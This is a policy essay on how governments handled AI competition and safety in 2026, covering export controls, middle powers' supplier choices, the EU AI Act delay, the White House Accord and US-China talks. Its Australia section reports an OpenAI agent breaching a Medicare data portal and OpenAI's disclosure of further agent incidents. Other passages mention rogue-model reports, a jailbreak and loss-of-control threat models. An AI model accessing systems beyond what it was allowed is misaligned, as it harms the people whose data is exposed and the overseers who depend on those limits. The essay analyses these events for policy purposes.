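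The effect on foreign users depends on whether the ministries treat publishing a model's weights as an export. If they do, officials would in practice be deciding whether a model could be open at all, because a licence to publish the weights would let everyone have them. It could not name the buyer and the use, as a licence to sell a model to one hospital abroad can. Officials could not recall the copies of Kimi K3 that are already abroad, so the limits would matter for its successors.

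The government's reasons are mixed. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Refusing to let a company publish a model for that reason would be the evidence of a policy shift that was missing in January. But the same proposal also covers chip designs and twelve solar technologies, including ways of making polysilicon, the main raw material for solar panels. Solar technology raises no concern about human control, and China leads the world in solar manufacturing, so those entries suggest that officials also want to protect industrial leads. The catalogue has served as a bargaining tool too. In August 2020, while the American government was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say over the deal.

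Protecting a lead makes less sense for AI models than for solar panels, because American companies already have stronger models. Withholding a Chinese model would mainly deny it to the developing countries China is courting. Withholding could still make sense if Chinese models were catching up, or if officials wanted something to trade for chips. But in July Xi had urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and importers who remember that speech may take the next promise of openness less seriously.

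### Whether partners replaced rules at home

China kept tightening its domestic AI rules while it built a bloc, in the same months that it founded the Shanghai organisation and ratified the agreement. Domestic rules may even help a government abroad, because a government that offers to write common standards needs some of its own to propose.

The United States has competed abroad both while increasing its supervision of AI at home and while reducing it. The Biden administration increased its pressure on China and its domestic supervision of AI. Under Trump, the exports programme began on the same day as the AI Action Plan, which promised to remove rules. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and the exports programme did not require the repeal, so the shared date does not show that he gave up regulation in exchange for building a bloc.

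The two policies conflicted in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's 18-day ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models also cut off the company's customers abroad. A government deciding whether to buy a complete American AI system would now have to assume a higher chance of losing it. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 4% to 6% would be enough to make a shared alternative worth paying for.

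## The choices of states that cannot build frontier models

Most governments have to buy, rent or download the AI their countries use. These include the governments of middle powers, states such as Japan, Brazil and Britain that have economic or diplomatic weight but do not build frontier models on their own. In models of the AI race, the American or Chinese government can improve its chance of winning by dropping a safety rule. A middle power has almost no chance of winning, so it gains little in the race by dropping its rules and does little to make the race safer by keeping them. It would still suffer if another country's AI caused a disaster.

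A middle power's rules also have to work on companies based abroad. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, but a developer can avoid the Act's duties by withholding a model from Europe. Leicht adds in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that a developer can ask the American government for help when a European rule is too burdensome. Leicht thinks such rules work best while they are obscure enough for technical officials to negotiate quietly, but AI is no longer obscure.

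A foreign supplier also keeps part of the gain from AI, and the customer's government can't easily tax that part. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the half-secure ruler with political controls in place needed a gain of about 17% to adopt a technology. If foreign suppliers took a fifth of a 20% gain, only 16% would stay in the country, and that ruler would block the technology.

Finally, a supplier or its government can withdraw access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American restrictions of June 2026 cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, such as the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version. When the American government began to relax the ban, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations first, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos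 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). ENISA got access in September after five months of negotiations (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), almost as long as David Sacks's lowest estimate of the American lead over China.

### Four strategies

| Strategy | Conditions that favour it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Align with one supplier | A dangerous neighbour, or a supplier that needs something the country has | Less bargaining power once the country depends on the supplier |
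| Buy from both | No serious threat from either supplier, and no demand for exclusivity | Duplicate systems, and suspicion on both sides |
| Pool resources with similar states | Partners with money, similar needs and a way to settle disputes | Slow decisions and shared control |
| Press for international limits | A leading state that is willing, or a group that controls something the leaders need | Diplomatic effort, and retaliation if the limits have force |

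Chatham House, a British think tank, describes full alignment as a commitment to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. The country avoids the expense of specialising in part of the supply chain and doesn't bargain collectively with other middle powers. But this leaves it with little to withhold if its supplier changes the terms. Forethought, a research organisation, therefore advises middle powers to build things that powerful AI will need, such as factories, batteries and chips. It doesn't recommend developing frontier models, because it thinks catching up with the United States would be too hard.

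A second supplier insures a country against being cut off by the first. Suppose AI is worth 10 units a year to a country and each supplier has a 10% chance of cutting it off. With one supplier, the country can expect to get 9 units a year. With two whose decisions are independent, it loses access to both only 1% of the time and can expect 9.9, so a complete second system is worth up to 0.9 units a year. But the second supplier adds no protection if the first refuses to serve anyone who also buys from it.

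Kazakhstan has so far avoided that choice. It announced a $2 billion agreement with Nvidia in November 2025, and eight months later, as Asia Society reports, it was among the founders of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. The country also added rules while courting two suppliers. Its president signed a general AI law in November 2025 that bans practices such as social scoring.

### The European Union postpones part of its law

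The EU published the AI Act in July 2024. Two months later Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology and that its rules were part of the reason. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. In November it proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendments took effect on 27 July.

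The table gives the legal position on 5 December 2026. It draws on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, and on the European Commission's *AI Act*.

| Rules | Position |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans, including social scoring | Apply since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
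| Transparency duties | Apply since 2 August 2026, though some older systems had until 2 December to mark AI-made content |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 |

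The EU therefore withdrew one proposal, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and kept the rest of the act in force. In a smaller change, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a particular level of AI knowledge but must still promote it, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

The delay had a practical cause as well as a political one. Companies that follow an official European standard can presume they comply with the act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Without the postponement, companies would have had to follow the high-risk rules before anyone had told them in detail how.

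Missing standards cannot explain why the EU softened the training duty, or why member governments welcomed the law as a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service. American pressure also favoured looser rules, since President Trump had repeatedly attacked European technology rules. But which rules the EU postponed suggests that lost competitiveness mattered more. If the EU had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have relaxed its rules on general-purpose models, which mostly bind American companies. It kept those rules and expanded its AI Office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The rules it postponed would have burdened many European employers, banks and manufacturers. The EU could still defer to Washington in practice by enforcing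 the rules on models leniently, as Leicht expects.

Critics of the AI Act were not satisfied either. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they only delay the requirements for high-risk systems and leave them largely unchanged. If Raposo is right, the same argument will return before December 2027. A second postponement would be much better evidence of a lasting policy shift than the first, because the lack of standards should no longer be an excuse.

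The other part of the European response is public computing. On 30 July 2026, three days after the amendments took effect, the Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. It hopes for €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that governments had committed only about €1 billion of this and that the chips would still come from American companies. At its recent rate, Alibaba would spend the full €30 billion (about $34 billion) in fourteen months.

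The project would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing public network, and European laboratories could use it without an American cloud company's permission. It would not protect them from an American export ban on the next generation of chips. Pooling money helps middle powers share the cost of a data centre, but it doesn't give them a factory for advanced chips. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, quotes a June report in which the Commission expects European businesses and authorities to keep relying on American AI providers. The five largest cloud companies in the EU are all American.

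### Britain postpones a promise

Britain had no comparable law to relax. Its government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. In its June 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party, then in opposition, promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and it won the election in July.

On 13 January 2025 the new government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, whose 50 recommendations came from the technology investor Matt Clifford. The government promised to increase publicly owned AI computing power twentyfold by 2030 and to create growth zones where data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster. On 14 February it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would no longer study bias or freedom of speech, but it kept its work on cyberattacks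 and chemical and biological weapons, and added a team on criminal misuse. Later that month *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the promised AI bill to align with the Trump administration. By the end of 2025 they had not introduced it.

The growth plan and the delayed bill seem to have had different causes. The government commissioned the plan in July 2024, months before Americans elected Trump, so a weak economy explains it better than American pressure. American pressure is a more plausible cause of the delay, which the change of government cannot explain because the new government had itself promised the rules. The renaming came three days after Vance's speech at the Paris summit, where Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. But timing alone is modest evidence, and a government that wanted data centres had its own reasons to keep American companies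 happy.

Public spending is firmer evidence of a change in priorities. In August 2024 the government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that it said its predecessor had not funded, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June 2025 it revived the supercomputer with up to £750 million, but it had still not written its bill on frontier models.

Britain had no binding rule on frontier models to withdraw. It postponed a promised rule and kept voluntary testing. In February 2025 it also introduced a bill with a narrower rule, which would make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. The EU's new ban covers similar material. Both governments became stricter about a harm that voters find repellent and that no respectable company needs to cause, so the restrictions did not make them less competitive.

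Closer alignment with the United States brought Britain money but also new demands, because a supplier of AI can use it to bargain over other matters. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, American technology companies pledged £31 billion of investment in Britain as the two governments signed a technology agreement. That December the American government suspended the agreement over unrelated disputes, including ones about Britain's tax on digital services and its food standards.

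### The United Arab Emirates divides its purchases

The United Arab Emirates has the money and cheap energy that AI companies need, but it depends on foreign chips. The country's national security adviser chairs its main AI company, G42. G42 used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies, so American officials feared that advanced chips or designs would reach China through Abu Dhabi. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware.

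The rewards came in stages, beginning in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement with security commitments that both governments supported. In May 2025 Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two countries announced a data-centre campus that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The UAE has since joined Pax Silica and stayed out of the Chinese-led organisation.

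The Emirates still use Chinese AI. In September 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The government had given up Chinese hardware to get American chips, but it could keep using Chinese software such as Qwen, which required none of the equipment that worried Washington.

American pressure clearly led the Emirates to change whom they bought from, but not how they regulated AI. The Emirati federal government had relied on guidelines and general laws, such as its 2021 data protection law, so it had no broad AI law to withdraw or postpone. The binding limits on the country's largest data centres come mostly from the conditions of American export licences. A customer country can therefore leave the supervision of its most powerful AI to the supplier's government, which will put its own security first.

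Few countries could copy the Emirates' strategy. The Emirates had plenty of electricity and capital, which American companies were short of. A poorer country that gave up Chinese equipment would have less reason to expect 35,000 chips in return.

### Could middle powers stop the race together?

Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, think that all of these national strategies would fail if AI progressed fast enough. Their model rests on four assumptions:

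1. AI will automate the main bottlenecks in AI research.
2. The country with the best AI will then also improve fastest, so its lead can only grow.
3. The lead will eventually allow it to overpower every other state.
4. No international arrangement will stop this.

Under these assumptions, the superpowers race until one of them dominates the world, a losing superpower attacks while it still can, or humanity loses control of the AI. A middle power can only ally with one superpower and hope, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if that superpower wins the race, keeps control of the AI, avoids a major war and afterwards respects the sovereignty of a country it no longer needs. If each of these had an independent 70% chance, the wager would have a 24% chance of success.

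In a companion paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers form a coalition instead. Members would accept inspections and limits on dangerous AI research like those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the system, and restrict AI services from those countries. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines for research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

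The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. As the coalition grew, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow too. Each superpower could also badly weaken the other by joining first, so Amadori and colleagues think both might eventually prefer cooperation to racing.

The second assumption, about the growing lead, is disputable because a follower may be able to steal or copy the leader's methods. Amadori and colleagues accept that their forecasts become much less certain if progress stalls before AI can automate research. But governments could reasonably act on the mere risk of a runaway lead. The whole proposal also depends on a weaker assumption, that enough governments would join and then stay when the superpowers retaliated.

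The thresholds for joining are easier to meet than they look. The EU and India alone would pass both, with roughly 21% of the world's output and 23% of its people. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30% of output but only about 9% of people, so in practice the coalition needs India or several other large developing countries. But India would have to act against a supplier it recently chose when it joined Pax Silica, and the EU would have to act against the American cloud providers that its businesses rely on and cannot yet replace.

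Staying in the coalition is harder, because every country would benefit from its success whether or not it belonged. Suppose a government thinks the coalition lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and would lower it by only 9 if the government left. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 20 years' national income, its membership is worth 20% of a year's income, and it should put up with severe sanctions rather than leave. A small country might think its departure would change the chance by only a tenth of a point. Its membership would then be worth 2% of a year's income, and an American offer of chips and lower tariffs could easily be worth more.

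Leicht similarly objects that the all-in strategy has no way out and richly rewards defectors. Amadori and colleagues try to limit the problem by having all members act in unison, so that retaliation falls on everyone. This would keep any member from being singled out, but each could still be tempted by a private deal. The coalition could punish defectors heavily, but governments that foresaw this would be slower to join.

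Timing makes the problem worse, because the coalition would be strongest now, when fewer governments are convinced that they need it. Amadori and colleagues recognise that once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it may accept even complete economic isolation for a chance of total victory. They also expect the states that hold chokepoints, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, to lose much of their leverage within a few years as the superpowers build their own supply chains. Chinese contacts quoted by Asia Society similarly estimated that China would have its own usable versions of the most advanced chip-printing machines in about five years.

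### What governments asked for in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to the subject. Asia Society reports that the UN received more than 1,500 submissions. In theirs, governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, data and computing power, while most non-government groups put safety first.

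Secretary-General António Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI to pay for such help, and more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training and research network. Governments had good reason to ask for money at a meeting where a fund was on offer, so their submissions may understate how much they worry about safety. The organisations that chose to write may care more about safety than the general public does. Even so, the governments' answers are a bad sign for the coalition proposed by Amadori and colleagues, which would ask its members to give up foreign AI services that most governments want more of.

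The priorities make sense for countries that have benefited little from AI so far. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) observes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about "missed uses". Chesterman also cites a UN advisory body's finding that the seven rich countries of the G7 had joined all the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

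One bargain could cover both AI capacity and safety. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. Some people Graylin met in Shanghai supported an international standard for testing AI safety, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the nuclear bargain mainly restrained the countries that received the help. The countries that most need restraining in AI build the frontier models themselves, so a fund for skills and computing power gives them no reason to accept limits.

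## When danger leads governments back to regulation

The American and Chinese governments would have a reason to accept limits on frontier AI if they came to fear it more than they fear each other. This is the main alternative to explanations based on competition. As AI becomes more capable, accidents, misuse and loss of control could become harmful enough that officials restrict it at home or seek an agreement abroad. In the worked game between two governments, raising the perceived risk from 10% to 30% made restraint worthwhile for a government that trusted its rival.

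Fear after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led the American and Soviet governments to make two agreements. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Both governments kept improving their weapons, however, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

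### The White House Accord

American AI executives changed their position before their government did. Sheehan and Zhuang describe months of news stories about models "going rogue", after which the heads of leading companies called for slower development. More than 1,000 employees of those companies had already said that safety might require a slowdown.

President Trump was unmoved at first. In mid-September he compared AI's critics to "very negative forces", according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

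On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

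In December the companies and the administration agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

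A company that misses these deadlines breaks no law, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is watching as chair of the task force that agreed on the dates. Putting an intelligence official in charge suggests that the administration sees the danger mainly as a national security matter, but it doesn't give the task force power to stop a release.

Voluntary promises can be a first step towards law or a substitute for it. The Biden administration obtained them from seven AI companies in July 2023 and eight more that September, while it was moving "urgently on regulatory action", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). At the end of October, Biden issued an order requiring companies to report safety tests. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later.

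The evidence is mixed on whether Trump's accord will lead to regulation. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

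Trump may also have signed the accord to reassure voters. He signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, when most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But his officials returned to the subject in December, after the elections, and set deadlines. They would have had little reason to do this if he had wanted only to reassure voters, so it is modest evidence that some of them want the accord to work.

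### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes legislation for frontier laboratories. They would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators on site, and the government could block risky training. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

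The waiting period targets AI that speeds up AI research, the capability officials find hardest to see. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only when adequate safeguards are in place (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. His opposition was unsurprising, since he had written in the spring that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as CGTN reported.

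The charge of regulatory capture has some merit, because an established company can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new one, and Anthropic would gain if the rules kept competitors away from the frontier. But the waiting period and the power to block training would restrict whichever company had the strongest model most, and Anthropic has one of the strongest. Congress could test the charge by exempting companies well behind the frontier. If Anthropic still supported the bill, capture would be a poor explanation of its motives.

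The plan would also reduce America's lead over China, a drawback that Sacks's phrase leaves out. If all research stopped for two to three months while Chinese laboratories kept working, the wait would use up a third of the lead Sacks had estimated. Three such waits would use up all of it. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models, but the threat to the lead explains why Amodei tied his proposal to chips. In his September essay, he warned that America's ability to slow down would be "limited by the lead" its companies had. He therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them, and to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in other countries, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

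In November the Commerce Department restricted that rented computing power, acting on the part of Amodei's programme meant to hold China back. By early December the government had adopted none of his binding limits on American laboratories, relying instead on voluntary promises. The restriction doesn't show that the essay persuaded anyone, since the new chip rules also followed spying allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, which China's foreign ministry called groundless.

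Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Smaller-scale research at the company continues in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If they are right, a delay by one company, even a leading one, achieves very little, which is an argument for involving governments.

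### A breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

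The breach is a useful test of whether an incident alone can produce rules, because the Australian government had recently decided against them. It proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, then set them aside in December 2025 in favour of existing laws. No rival state changed its position between that decision and the breach, and the damage was small. So far the breach has changed the government's agenda but not the law. By November the government was preparing a crackdown, but a plan made in the weeks after an embarrassment can easily be weakened before it becomes law.

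A government also cannot respond to an incident it doesn't know about. For about three months, OpenAI knew more about the security of an Australian public service than Australian ministers did. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Public alarm therefore depended more on when OpenAI disclosed the incidents than on when they happened. A duty to report such incidents promptly would be the most natural rule to adopt after the Medicare breach, and would hardly hinder OpenAI's research.

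Officials have moved much faster where they already had the power to act. Chinese regulators slowed approvals of assisted driving after the fatal Xiaomi crash of March 2025. In June 2026, the American government used existing export law to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models within days of learning about a jailbreak. Australian ministers had no similar power over an AI agent built in San Francisco, so they had to start with legislation. A country's response to an accident may depend as much on its existing laws as on how frightened its officials are.

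### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to open talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. American and Chinese officials had already held one round of talks in Geneva in 2024. A ChinaFile contributor writes that those talks made no meaningful progress and that foreign ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

The first new exchange took place in September, during trade negotiations. The Chinese account called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails at the time. When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create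 an incident-reporting channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to try to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This resembles the "AI safety in parallel" that Sheehan (2026) recommended in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* and described as modest but vital. Neither government would have to trust the other much, because each would do its own testing.

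Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement.

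Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the officials responsible for it met in November as planned. The leaders did discuss AI. The main reported result was a principle about military decisions. It is known from the American side, but no text has been published and there is no way to check it.

The principle goes further than the one Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But governments probably give up little by accepting it, because few generals want to hand a major operation to a machine. They would give up more by extending it to small weapons that choose their own targets, where keeping a human in the loop can slow a soldier down.

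American reports of Chinese commitments also deserve some caution. After the September summit, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the Chinese account of the November meeting, Trump uses the term, but Xi still talks about artificial intelligence.

Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The two statements are consistent if Trump accepts limits on military uses of AI but not on what American companies build.

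Xi's call suits China's interests, just as Trump's reluctance suits America's. A country whose models are behind gains from any limit that slows the country ahead, and Chinese companies are already subject to binding rules at home. Xi would therefore have reason to talk about human control even if he did not fear losing it. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the two men met, and their agreement on the danger did not soften those rules. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the rules among the main tests of the improved relations.

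### Chinese reactions to a slowdown

Sheehan and Zhuang think Amodei's remarks about China provoked the official reaction more than the idea of a slowdown did, and the timing supports their view. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and the employees had all said that AI might have to slow down. Chinese media covered these statements, but officials made no statement of their own. The official attacks began only after the September essay. *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script". State media objected that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back first and then design the world's safety rules without China.

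*Global Times* also accused American companies of using China to justify regulatory barriers against their American competitors. This is similar to Sacks's complaint, although he wants the United States to stay ahead and *Global Times* does not.

Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than rejection. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that anyone could make a slowdown work. In a negotiation, an inspection system might satisfy people who think a slowdown is unworkable, but not those who think it is a trap. The influential specialists who privately showed interest in a slowdown were talking to an American research institute, so they may be unusually open to the idea.

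The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI research, regards Chinese statements of concern as promising signals. A few days before the Shenzhen summit, the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

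The record of Chinese regulators is the best reason for doubt. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) found that information control was a central aim of China's early rules on algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. An official who promises to keep AI safe could mean only that it will not say anything the Party dislikes. A foreign government would be making a serious mistake if it read that promise as a commitment to restrain frontier research.

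Information control cannot explain the *Qiushi* passage, though, because a warning about human extinction does not help censor a chatbot. The passage is closer to the September safety framework's provisions on loss of control. By safety, Chinese officials probably mean both information control and preventing loss of control of AI, but they have enforced the first for much longer. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If regulators allow that without conditions, the warning will not have affected the research it was about.

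### Learning, protecting a lead, or putting on a show

Three explanations fit some or all of these moves. Officials may have learned that AI is dangerous. A leading country may be using the language of safety to stay ahead. Or governments may be doing something visible and easy because people expect them to act.

| Explanation | Whom the limits should bind | What should prompt them | What should happen if a rival catches up |
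|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about danger | The country's own strongest models, including unreleased ones | Accidents and alarming test results | The limits stay, or the government seeks a joint agreement |
| Protecting a lead | Foreign users and weaker competitors | A narrowing gap | Limits at home disappear and limits on foreigners tighten |
| Symbolic action | Nobody in practice | Elections, summits and scandals | Very little changes |

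The November chip rules look like an attempt to protect the American lead in AI, which Bessent called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. But a government that had sincerely learned to fear AI might also start with such rules, since a longer lead would give its laboratories time to be careful. The June restrictions on Anthropic are also mixed evidence, because a demonstrated danger prompted them but they were aimed at foreigners. The Shenzhen agreement has so far been mostly symbolic.

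The accord could still turn out to be any of the three, and its first deadlines won't settle which. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the companies have a 95% chance of hiring auditors on time if the administration is serious and an 80% chance if the accord is for show. An observer who thought the two equally likely would be only 54% confident that the administration was serious after seeing the auditors hired. A delayed release would be much stronger evidence, because losing weeks of sales costs a company more than hiring an auditor. If a serious administration had a 30% chance of holding back a leading American model because of an audit, and an unserious one had a 2% chance, seeing such a delay would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 94%.

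The clearest test would come if an audit found serious dangers in a leading American model just before its release, with a Chinese competitor close behind. If the government delayed the release anyway, it would be treating the danger as more important than the rivalry. If it allowed the release, either it was protecting the American lead or it had never meant the audits to matter. Outsiders could distinguish these cases only if someone published the auditor's findings.

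The equivalent case in China would be a model that follows the government's political line and has many foreign users, but gets a worrying result in a biological or loss-of-control test. Regulators would have no reason to stop it on information-control grounds. The proposed export limits on models with at least 2 trillion parameters may eventually produce such a case, although officials could also use those limits to protect an industrial lead.

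### Whether restriction has reduced spending

There is no sign that any of the American, Chinese or European restrictions of 2026 reduced a government's spending on AI development. The American government announced up to $5 billion in awards for the Genesis Mission in the month after it shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models. Chinese regulators tightened their rules on agents and human-like services while the AI+ programme continued. The European Union invited bids for its gigafactories three days before its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect.

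Budgets change slowly, so a fear that took hold in September could not have shown up in most of them by December. The long fall in private investment after China's crackdown on technology companies covers a longer period, but a weak economy and American chip controls could also explain it. The fall is also poor evidence of what safety rules would do, because little of the crackdown concerned AI.

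If governments were becoming more worried about danger than about rivalry, they would probably also begin to shift money within their development budgets from building stronger models to testing and securing them. That shift would be easy to miss if the total budget kept growing. Anthropic has so far made the clearest sacrifice of development for safety by postponing a training run, which is now due to start in January.
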